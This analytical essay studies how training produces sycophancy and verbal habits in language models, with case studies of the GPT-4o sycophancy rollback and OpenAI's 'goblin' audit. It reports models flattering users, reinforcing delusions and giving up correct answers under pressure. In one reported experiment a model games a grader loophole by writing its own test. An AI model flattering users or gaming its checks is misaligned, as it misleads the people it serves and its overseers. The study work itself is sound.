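Almost none of the preference data looked sycophantic. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and none of the preferred answers in those pairs wrongly accepted the correction. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. These data do not fit the usual explanation that preferred answers agree with the user more often.

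### How firmly the model held its answer

All of these tests count how often an answer changes. Yao and colleagues argue that this rate mixes up how strongly the user's claim shifts the model towards another answer and how strongly the model favoured its original answer. They separated the two in 13 checkpoints from five model families, using multiple-choice questions and the probability the model gave each option.

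Let p₀(a) be the probability of the model's own answer before anyone makes a claim, and p₀(x) that of the option the user will name. The model's lead is

gap₀ = ln p₀(a) − ln p₀(x)

The researchers measure the lead again after adding the user's claim and call the reduction the "push". The answer can change to x only if the push is at least as large as gap₀.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong answer 20%. The right answer leads by ln 3, or about 1.1, in log-odds, so the model changes its answer if a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards the wrong one. After further training, the model gives the same options 95% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6. If the same claim now shifts the log-odds by 3, the right answer is still ahead by nearly 5 to 1. The claim influences the trained model twice as much, yet the trained model would appear less sycophantic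 on a test that counts changed answers.

Training after the base stage made the models firmer, multiplying their typical lead by about 2 to 20. SycEval scores may have fallen between the base and SFT checkpoints because the models became more certain of their answers, without giving less weight to the user's claims.

Yao and colleagues also found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. In the first, the claim comes in the same prompt as the question. Every base model already responded to such claims, and responded more to a professor's than to those of a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training changed the size of these effects but rarely their order. But the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement of B, so some of what looks like deference is only a response to seeing an option mentioned.

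The second kind appears when the user objects to the model's answer. When the objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every SFT, DPO and final checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, even when the answers compared were equally firm. In Tülu 3, SFT produced the highest rate of abandoned answers and DPO lowered it, while in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the rate rose at every stage.

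When the objection named another answer, the trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Most switched almost as often when they had been nearly certain. OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception and gave up only about a quarter of its own.

A comparison of chatbot versions should therefore test claims in the first prompt separately from later objections, and objections that name an answer separately from those that don't. If an API returns token probabilities, an outsider can also calculate the gap and push. If it doesn't, they can roughly estimate how firm each answer is by asking each question many times without pressure.

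### Following 741 checkpoints

Testing one checkpoint per stage can miss changes within a stage. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pre-training. They described an action to the model, such as baking peanuts into biscuits for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asked whether it was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed, and the model gave a second verdict.

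Their measure of giving way is

share of verdicts changed after disagreement − share changed after a neutral remark

The subtraction matters because early checkpoints often change their verdicts even after a neutral remark. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's main pre-training stage, the model changed 46% of its verdicts after such a remark. Disagreement added another 24 percentage points. The next stage of pre-training, called mid-training, was shorter, and its data included instructions and answers. Within 2,000 steps of mid-training, the effect of disagreement had risen to 59 points.

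The finished base model therefore already had much of the behaviour, apparently because its last pre-training data resembled a conversation with an assistant. Among the other lineages, K2-Horizon showed the behaviour from its first available checkpoint, while in Apertus, an open Swiss model, the effect stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the effect typically changed by 11 points between the base and final models, in either direction.

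Two features of Huang and Cai's test made the model more likely to give way, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers when a user objects. In Huang and Cai's main measure, the user's opinion named the opposite verdict, and the model was defending a verdict that it might never have given itself.

Huang and Cai then found that two models with the same base often gave in to the user's disagreement on different questions. In the peanut example, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's chat model, although both started from Llama 3.1 8B.

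In models that went through SFT, the pattern of which questions a model gives way on under pressure forms mostly after pre-training. The researchers predicted this pattern for the final Tülu 3 8B model from a related checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added that checkpoint's own pattern under pressure. This removed 85% of the remaining error when the checkpoint was Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint, but only 19% when it was a model trained separately from the same base. So if a new version gives way on different questions, that is not good evidence that it has a new base model.

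A fair test uses questions chosen without reference to either version's mistakes. Suppose an outsider tests the new version only on the 50 questions where the old version gave way most readily. The new version will probably seem better, even if it gives way just as often overall, because it does so on different questions.

### Habits that arrive with the training data

Developers such as OpenAI use existing models to write some of their SFT examples, so a new model can copy a habit that no reward in its own training encouraged. Suppose version A flatters users in 10% of its replies. The company trains version B heavily on users' ratings, and the rate rises to 25%. It drops the ratings for version C but uses many of B's answers as SFT examples, and C flatters users in 20% of its replies. An outsider who compares A with C might wrongly conclude that C was trained too hard on ratings, when it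 copied the flattery from B's answers.

New training data are a confounder that outsiders can rarely check. They also make studies of open models harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues note that more advanced models, which had already gone through preference tuning, generated much of the SFT data for the three models they tested. Some of the sycophancy that appeared at the SFT stage may therefore have come from the preference tuning of those more advanced models.

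An experiment by Blank and colleagues supports this possibility. They took the preferred answers from Olmo 3's DPO data, discarded the rejected ones, and continued SFT on what remained. The model then gave way 21.3% of the time, up from 12.5%. This increase was a bit less than half the increase from DPO. The model was only imitating answers written by other models, with no reward or comparison involved. But the experiment had no control group trained on answers written by people. Kaplan's work showed that fine-tuning on even correct, harmless examples can change unrelated behaviour, so some of the increase may have had nothing to do with who wrote the answers.

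Yang and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy directly in the training data. They recorded a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and used the average difference as a direction for sycophancy. They then scored each training dataset by how strongly its examples activated that direction. SFT and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three models, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. In each model, the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT datasets.

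The examples in those datasets weaken this evidence. One of the highest-scoring sets consists of mathematics problems about invented people, such as a Mr. Johnson taking his three children to a swimming pool. Another contains summaries of friendly emails. Neither is sycophantic in any ordinary sense, so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone or the presence of named people. Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activity also increased its sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale.

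Filtering the data may not help either. Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000 of the training pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, using a method that had removed much of another unwanted behaviour. The trained model still gave in to users about as often as before. Sycophancy seems to come from the small effects of a very large number of ordinary answers, so a developer could read through its new data, find nothing wrong and still release a more sycophantic model.

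### From open models to commercial chatbots

Given Yang and colleagues' results, an outsider should be less confident that preference tuning made a chatbot more sycophantic. How much less confident depends on how closely the open models resemble commercial ones.

Size is an obvious difference, because most of these tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues found the same main effects when they repeated their single-prompt tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and Huang and Cai included some models of 32 and 70 billion. The best commercial models are probably larger still, and they often reason at length before answering. None of the four studies tested such reasoning, and Kaplan found that it can hide a tendency acquired in training.

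The studies of open models show that preference tuning does not always add much sycophancy, but they don't test the usual theory, which is that sycophancy comes from people rewarding chatbots for agreeing with them. The preference data for these models did not come from people choosing the answers they liked. GPT models judged Tülu 3's pairs, and SmolLM3 used Tülu 3's preference data. Olmo 3's pairs came mostly from the same kind of judging and from the rule that the larger model's answer is better. The studies therefore don't show what happens when a company rewards its chatbot for pleasing users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

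The training methods also differ. These developers used DPO offline, so the model learned from a fixed set of answers. RLHF scores new answers that the model writes during training, so it can find and reinforce kinds of flattery that nobody put in the data. If the company also updates the reward model from users' ratings, anything that pleases users can influence the next round of training. A small effect of offline DPO is therefore weak evidence that RLHF on live feedback would also have a small effect.

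Even where preference tuning clearly increased sycophancy, the increase alone does not show over-optimisation, because none of the studies measured the overall quality of the models' answers. Most also tested only one checkpoint at the end of each later stage.

Blank and colleagues came closest to running a dose-response test. They trained separate copies of Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on different numbers of preference pairs from the two Qwen models and also measured each copy's accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

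| Preference pairs used | Gave way when challenged | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 56.6% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% | 56.8% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% | 57.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% | 57.3% |

With more pairs, the models also became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, which is what DPO rewards. The proxy reward and sycophancy therefore rose together. Accuracy also rose slightly, though perhaps only because the scoring program could read more of the replies. If accuracy stands in for the gold reward, there is no sign of over-optimisation in this range.

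If we instead take standing by a correct answer as the gold reward, quality fell from the smallest dose onward. That fits a flaw in the preference data better than too much training on a useful signal. A proper test for over-optimisation would also have needed independent judges to rate each copy's ordinary answers, and enough additional training to see whether those ratings eventually fell.

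## Using a rollback as an experiment: GPT-4o in April 2025

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial chatbot to find out which change made it worse. But a company sometimes withdraws an update and restores the previous version, which gives them a second change to study. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained almost at once. OpenAI then described what it had changed in training, which developers seldom do.

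### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free accounts had received the old version overnight and that paying users would get it later that day.

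Users had meanwhile shared many examples of extravagant praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea "has potential". A more worrying example appears in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), which reports a screenshot that appeared to show ChatGPT telling a user it was proud of them for coming off their medication. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* describes ChatGPT telling a user that choosing to save a toaster rather than three cows and two cats was not wrong, "just revealing".

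OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The screenshots show that the behaviour occurred but not how common it was, because people tend to post the most striking answers.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff called HH, did best in A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test chat performance, personality and skills such as mathematics and programming, also looked good overall. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

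Some expert testers felt that HH was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some of the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released HH despite the testers' doubts because users in the A/B tests liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

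### A/B tests as evidence about the proxy reward

Outsiders can rarely observe the proxy reward, but OpenAI's A/B tests are a good substitute here. They compare versions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update added a reward based on the same kind of rating. The tests also record which of two answers users prefer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of such choices. HH's success in the tests is therefore evidence that training had raised user approval, but not independent evidence that the answers were better.

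The result also helps to identify the fault. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs ratings, and thinks it was probably too easy to over-optimise against. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, over-optimised models produced answers that the reward model overrated. If HH had mainly exploited such errors, real users should have disliked its answers, but in a small test they liked them. The main weakness was therefore probably in user approval as a target, not in the reward model's predictions of it.

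Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With thumbs ratings, the user always does both. A person who wrote a business plan has more reason than a stranger to reward an answer that praises the plan.

OpenAI also used user approval twice, first as a reward in training and then to choose among the finished candidate models. The second use further optimises for much the same proxy reward. It resembles best-of-n sampling, with whole models in place of single answers.

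A new version of a chatbot can win an A/B test overall even if it does serious damage in one kind of conversation. Suppose a test covers 1,000 conversations, of which 950 are everyday tasks and 50 are requests for personal advice. Users prefer the new version in 52% of the everyday tasks and 70% of the advice conversations, so it wins 529 of the 1,000. Experts agree with users about the everyday tasks but prefer the new version in only 20% of the advice conversations. By their judgment it still wins 504. Even a company with perfect judges would therefore have to examine the advice conversations separately to find the problem.

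Approval may also fade as people get used to a chatbot. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) writes that she enjoyed hearing that her outline was a "game-changer" until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. An A/B test could detect fading approval if it ran for several weeks and compared each person's early and late ratings.

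The public backlash does not show that average approval fell, because the people who complained online were not a random sample of users. OpenAI has not published users' ratings from the days after the release.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI listed several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

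The company was less sure about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It called the whole explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part".

Outsiders also can't tell whether the feedback signal was a new reward or an old one given more influence. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, but in its longer account it said this update introduced an additional signal. These statements could both be true if earlier versions had used the ratings less directly.

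Months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that teams at OpenAI had examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This firmer conclusion supports the company's account, but the report does not explain how the teams reached it. Retraining HH without the new reward would provide strong evidence, much stronger than reading through the list of changes.

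### The system prompt as a rival explanation

Before OpenAI published either account, its employee Aidan McLaughlin had blamed the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI had launched the model with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and had now found an antidote. A user known for extracting system prompts had recovered both versions. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

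Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" instruction as the cause and described the new prompt as a temporary workaround. Other observers reported that the instruction had been in the prompt for much longer. It had looked like a complete explanation because of its suspicious wording, its removal and an employee's confirmation.

If the instruction was already in place before 25 April, it cannot alone explain why ChatGPT changed that day. It could still have contributed, because new weights may respond more strongly to an old instruction. A model trained to please users might respond to "match the user's vibe" by agreeing with a user's delusion, where its predecessor only copied the user's informal style.

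### What the two fixes could have shown

OpenAI changed the prompt before it restored the old weights, so ChatGPT briefly combined the new weights with the revised prompt. Together with the periods before and after, this could have provided all four combinations of weights and prompt. The rates of flattery in the last column of the table are invented.

| Period | Weights | System prompt | Flattering answers per 100 |
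|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | old | original | 15 |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | new | original | 40 |
| Late on 27 April until the rollback | new | revised | 20 |
| After the rollback | old | revised | 12 |

With these numbers, the new weights caused the rise from 15 to 40 flattering answers per 100, since the original prompt was used with both sets of weights. The revised prompt then removed 20 and the rollback only another 8, which could make the prompt look like most of the problem. If OpenAI had restored the old weights first, the rollback would have removed 25 and the revised prompt only 3. Even when changing a prompt suppresses a fault, the original prompt may therefore not have caused it.

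The design depends on two assumptions about the prompt. The first is that the original prompt was the same before and after 24 April, which the observers' reports support only for the "vibe" instruction. The second is that the revised prompt stayed in place after the rollback. Goldman describes it as the prompt in use at that point, but OpenAI could have edited it again.

To separate the effects, an outsider would have needed answers to the same prompts collected over the weekend, between Sunday night and the rollback, and later in the week. Each prompt should have gone to a new chat with memory off, because restoring the old weights would not necessarily delete what ChatGPT had stored about a user. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes about 80 independent answers in each period, by the 2.8-standard-error rule used earlier. One person could have collected these by hand, but only by starting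 before OpenAI announced either fix.

The test should also have checked for sycophancy other than open praise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic may teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy. A prompt that bans flattery might therefore stop ChatGPT from calling a plan brilliant but not from confirming a mistaken calculation.

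The staggered rollback offered one more opportunity. On the morning of 29 April, free accounts had the old weights while some paying accounts probably still had the new ones. A tester could have sent the same prompts to both kinds of account that morning and again a day later. The effect of the new weights would then be

(paying − free on Tuesday) − (paying − free on Wednesday)

where each term is a rate of flattery. Subtracting Wednesday's difference removes anything that always distinguishes the two plans. The tester would have needed several paying accounts, because OpenAI gave the new version no public name and accounts may have switched at different times.

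### What a reversal proves

A rise in flattery just after a release could be a coincidence. For example, a news story might have led more people to look for it. Coincidence becomes much less likely if the flattery also falls when the company withdraws the release, because an outside cause would have to start and stop at the same times as the release. Medical researchers use this logic when they give a patient a drug, stop it, and check whether the symptoms return.

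A drop in complaints after a rollback is weaker evidence than a change in the chatbot's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Companies withdraw a version when complaints are near their peak, so the number would probably have fallen soon anyway. Announcing a fix may also make people stop looking for the fault. Repeatedly testing the chatbot with the same prompts avoids both problems.

A rollback removes every change at once, so even a perfectly measured reversal confirms only the size of the update's total effect. It does not show how much of that effect came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, from memory or from fresher data.

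A rollback also measures the fault only relative to the version the company restores. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a late-March version that staff called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and programming. The rollback could therefore remove only what HH had added. An outsider who treated GG as normal would have underestimated how sycophantic HH was.

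If OpenAI first used thumbs ratings as a direct reward in HH, that reward cannot have caused the sycophancy in GG. Training on users' choices between two answers could have caused it, as could the sources of sycophancy that the studies of open models found in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Measurements outside OpenAI

No outside tester seems to have published results from giving HH and GG the same prompts. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity (CNN, 2025). Without HH's answer to the same question, we can't infer anything from this reply about the effect of the rollback.

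In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued that the company had not run the right tests and asked what better ones would have revealed. He published the post on 8 May, more than a week after OpenAI withdrew HH. By then, tests of ChatGPT could measure how sycophantic the restored version was, but not how much better it was than HH.

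*Syco-bench*, an independent benchmark, would have been useful during the rollback. It measures whether a model sides with the user against a friend, adopts the user's position, prefers an idea because it is the user's, and plays along with delusions. It runs these tests with and without the system prompt from the provider's website. A fault that appeared in both conditions would have been evidence that the problem was in the weights.

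Nobody outside OpenAI can now make the comparison. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI never offered a dated snapshot of GPT-4o later than the one from November 2024, and that it removed the alias chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. Kirgis and colleagues tested that alias in October 2025 and found that GPT-4o still often reinforced delusions, but their results cannot show what the rollback changed six months earlier.

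### Over-optimisation, bad weights or an interaction

The case fits the main predictions of over-optimisation unusually well. User approval rose, expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI considered the thumbs ratings often useful, so they were not simply a bad reward. Lambert calls the episode partly ordinary over-optimisation and partly the result of training on user data without enough controls. *M-CARE* (2026), a proposal for describing faults in AI models as clinical cases, presents Goodhart's law as the established mechanism, but its only source is OpenAI's public statements, so it adds no new evidence.

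OpenAI has not reported how sycophancy or the quality of advice changed during training, so there is no evidence that quality rose before it fell. The reward may instead have been badly weighted from the start. OpenAI's statements are closer to this explanation, since they describe a primary reward signal that had lost influence.

The two explanations overlap more than they first appear to. Suppose a chatbot's warmth ranges from 0 to 10. The primary reward is highest at 2 and the thumbs reward at 8, and each falls with the square of the distance from its best value. If the thumbs reward has a share s of the total weight, the combined reward is highest at

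warmth = 2 + 6s

Suppose a warmth of 3 serves users best. Giving users' ratings one-sixth of the weight would lead training to exactly that point, so some weight on them is useful. Giving them half would lead it to 5. In that case, if training starts from a model at 2, quality improves until warmth reaches 3 and then declines, while the combined reward continues to rise. This is over-optimisation caused by bad weights. If training starts from a model at 4, every step makes quality worse, and stopping early would only limit the damage.

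OpenAI has not disclosed where HH's training started on any such scale. Its updates involve new post-training, so HH may not have started from GG. But if GG was already too sycophantic, as Altman's remark implies, then HH moved further in a direction that was already harmful. Over-optimisation may therefore describe the whole series of updates better than it describes the change from GG to HH.

OpenAI also suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but together tipped the model into sycophancy. This is possible, but the evidence that each change was harmless on its own is weak. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the thumbs reward alone could have made the model much more flattering and still have looked beneficial, especially if OpenAI judged it partly by users' ratings.

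Some observers thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. Lambert rejects this and blames mistakes in training and evaluation. OpenAI could have released HH because of its A/B results whether or not it wanted a flattering chatbot, so those results do not show which explanation is right.

The most likely cause is training that gave too much influence to user approval. OpenAI's two accounts and the later reporting support this explanation, and the A/B results are consistent with it. But nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI or its employees. It remains unknown whether the influence was excessive from the first step or only after some useful training. The contribution of memory and fresher data is also unknown.

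OpenAI could answer much of this with its own records. Testing the checkpoints from HH's training would show whether its advice improved before it got worse. Adding only the thumbs reward to GG's training would test for an interaction. If there is one, the reward should have little effect without the other changes.

Lawsuits might make such records public. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. No court has ruled on these allegations, and they concern ChatGPT's design in general, not how OpenAI chose HH.

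## Tracing a habit to a reward with the developer's records: creature words in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it had searched its training records to find out why its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. A similar search could have explained the previous year's flattery, which was a much more serious fault. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit started with GPT-5.1 or perhaps earlier, grew over several versions, and came from a reward for one optional personality. Outsiders could have taken the early steps of the investigation by counting words, but the later steps required data that only OpenAI had.

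### Counting goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages, so the habit could have been common or extremely rare. Whether outsiders could have detected the change also depends on those rates. Suppose the old version used "goblin" in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary answers and the new one in 2.75. By the 2.8-standard-error rule, an outsider would need about 96,000 answers from each version to detect the rise reliably.

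A count of mentions also includes answers where the word belongs, such as advice on a fantasy game. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both the share of answers that contain an expression and the share in which a human judge considers it unnecessary. OpenAI's percentages cover all mentions, although it checked the context for some words and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

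### The Nerdy personality

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and a second internal analysis showed where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Relative to the average response, the number of mentions per response was therefore

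with Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 times the average

without Nerdy: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 times the average

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 78, so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other.

OpenAI acknowledges that the prompt explains part of this, since it included an instruction for "playful use of language". People who choose a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games. An outsider could have ruled out the second explanation by sending the same questions through the API with and without the Nerdy prompt.

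Testing under the Nerdy prompt would also have made changes between versions much easier to detect. If the old version mentioned goblins in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and the new one in 2.75 times as many, about 1,200 answers from each would be enough to detect the increase, instead of 96,000. A rise under an identical prompt would have been good evidence that the weights had changed, but not that a reward had caused the change.

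### The reward audit

OpenAI suspected that the habit came from training its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to examine answers the models had written during reinforcement learning, comparing those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score answers with creature words higher.

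Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as an explanation for the result. But OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited. If the words made no difference to the reward, about half the datasets would favour them by chance. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the words. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only 1.3% of the time, but if OpenAI had checked 20 unrelated rewards in this way, the chance of at least one such result would be about 24%. With several hundred datasets, the probability of getting 76.2% by chance would be negligible.

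Even with 21 datasets, the reward is unlikely to have stood out by chance, because it belonged to the personality where OpenAI had already found most of the mentions of goblins.

The audit does not show that the creature words themselves raised the reward. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in each answer and scoring the answer again. In either case, training on the reward would make the words more common.

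OpenAI also does not say how much higher the scores were, but a small difference could be enough. Suppose training maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, as in the formula for RLHF given earlier. If answers with a creature word score Δ higher than otherwise similar answers, a fully optimised model multiplies their odds by

e^(Δ/λ)

With λ at 0.05, a reward difference of only 0.05 multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7), close to the rise in GPT-5.1. Real training usually stops before reaching this optimum.

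### How the habit spread to other personalities

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words also became more common in answers written without that prompt. The company counted mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. If mentions doubled, for example, they might have gone from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it.

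OpenAI wrote that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported this as fact. Another reward that applied in both settings could also have raised the rate of creature words in both. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would largely settle the question, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

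Outside researchers have since tested this kind of transfer. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train small models on answers that always mentioned goblins. They varied the system prompt used in training and then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts. Some of the models trained under a persona prompt had first gone through the same goblin training with no system prompt.

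| Goblin training | Answers with goblins under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona prompt alone left the habit almost entirely confined to that persona. But after the earlier training, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Training one persona may therefore spread a habit further if the model already has it in its ordinary answers. The goblin habit also stayed mostly confined when the study trained it only under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Habits from Nerdy training therefore don't always spread to other answers, and the model's earlier training may have mattered.

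That experiment used imitation, but OpenAI's explanation involves a reward. Zhao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a prompt that described an expert programmer. A loophole in the grader allowed the model to pass with a wrong solution by defining its own test. After training, the model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% when instructed not to. Behaviour rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread almost completely to others, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible.

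### The fall in March and the rise in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Based on the earlier shares, if the people who had used Nerdy moved to other personalities and saw goblins at the ordinary rate, the overall rate of goblin mentions would drop to 0.34 of its previous level.

This decline required no change to the weights. An outsider who tracked ChatGPT's average answers might have attributed it to retraining, but tests of a GPT-5.4 snapshot with no system prompt would have shown no decline.

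GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the habit. The company searched the model's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as creatures the models overused.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. A reward makes playful answers more common, and some of those answers contain creature words. The company then reuses some of the model's answers as SFT examples, and training on them makes the model use the words even more.

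Suppose the reward triples the rate of creature words in each version, and the SFT examples pass on half of that rate to the next version. If the first version starts at 1 per 10,000 answers, it finishes at 3. The second then goes from 1.5 to 4.5, and the third from 2.25 to 6.75. If the developer then removes the reward, the fourth version still uses creature words in about 3.4 of every 10,000 answers. The habit stops growing, but it fades slowly unless the developer also cleans the SFT data.

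OpenAI says it both removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. If later versions mention fewer goblins, outsiders will not be able to tell how much each measure contributed. Outsiders who test for this change should use the API, because Codex includes an instruction against creature words.

OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was still part of GPT-5.5's training, so the rise could have come from that reward, from the SFT examples or from both. It also does not say whether GPT-5.5's rate exceeded GPT-5.4's rate before Nerdy was retired or only the lower rate afterwards. If it exceeded the earlier rate, answers without Nerdy would have had to contain nearly three times as many mentions of goblins as before.

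### What outsiders could have found

| Step | Could an outsider do it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Count creature words in two versions | yes, with enough answers | snapshots or saved answers |
| Compare answers with and without the Nerdy prompt | yes | a copy of the prompt |
| Measure Nerdy's share of responses and mentions | no | usage records |
| Compare rewards for answers to the same task | no | training answers and their scores |
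| Follow mentions during training | no | checkpoints or training answers |
| Search the SFT examples | no | training data |

With the first two steps, an outsider could have shown that the weights had changed and that a playful prompt brought out the habit. They might have guessed that OpenAI had rewarded a nerdy style, but SFT examples in that style would also have explained the results. With GPT-5.5, they could easily have rejected the right explanation, because the habit grew in a version that did not offer the personality.

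### Whether this was over-optimisation

OpenAI's evidence that a reward encouraged creature words is strong. The words were concentrated in one personality, the reward for that personality favoured them, and they became more common during training. It is less clear that this was over-optimisation, which would also require overall quality to fall as the reward rose.

OpenAI did not publish any measure of quality, and some users' annoyance with one word does not show that the answers became worse overall. OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as potentially harmless or even charming, and people who chose Nerdy may have enjoyed several. A bad habit can also grow while a model gets better at its task. In the experiment with the programming loophole, average accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 45.4% while cheating increased, although accuracy varied considerably between runs.

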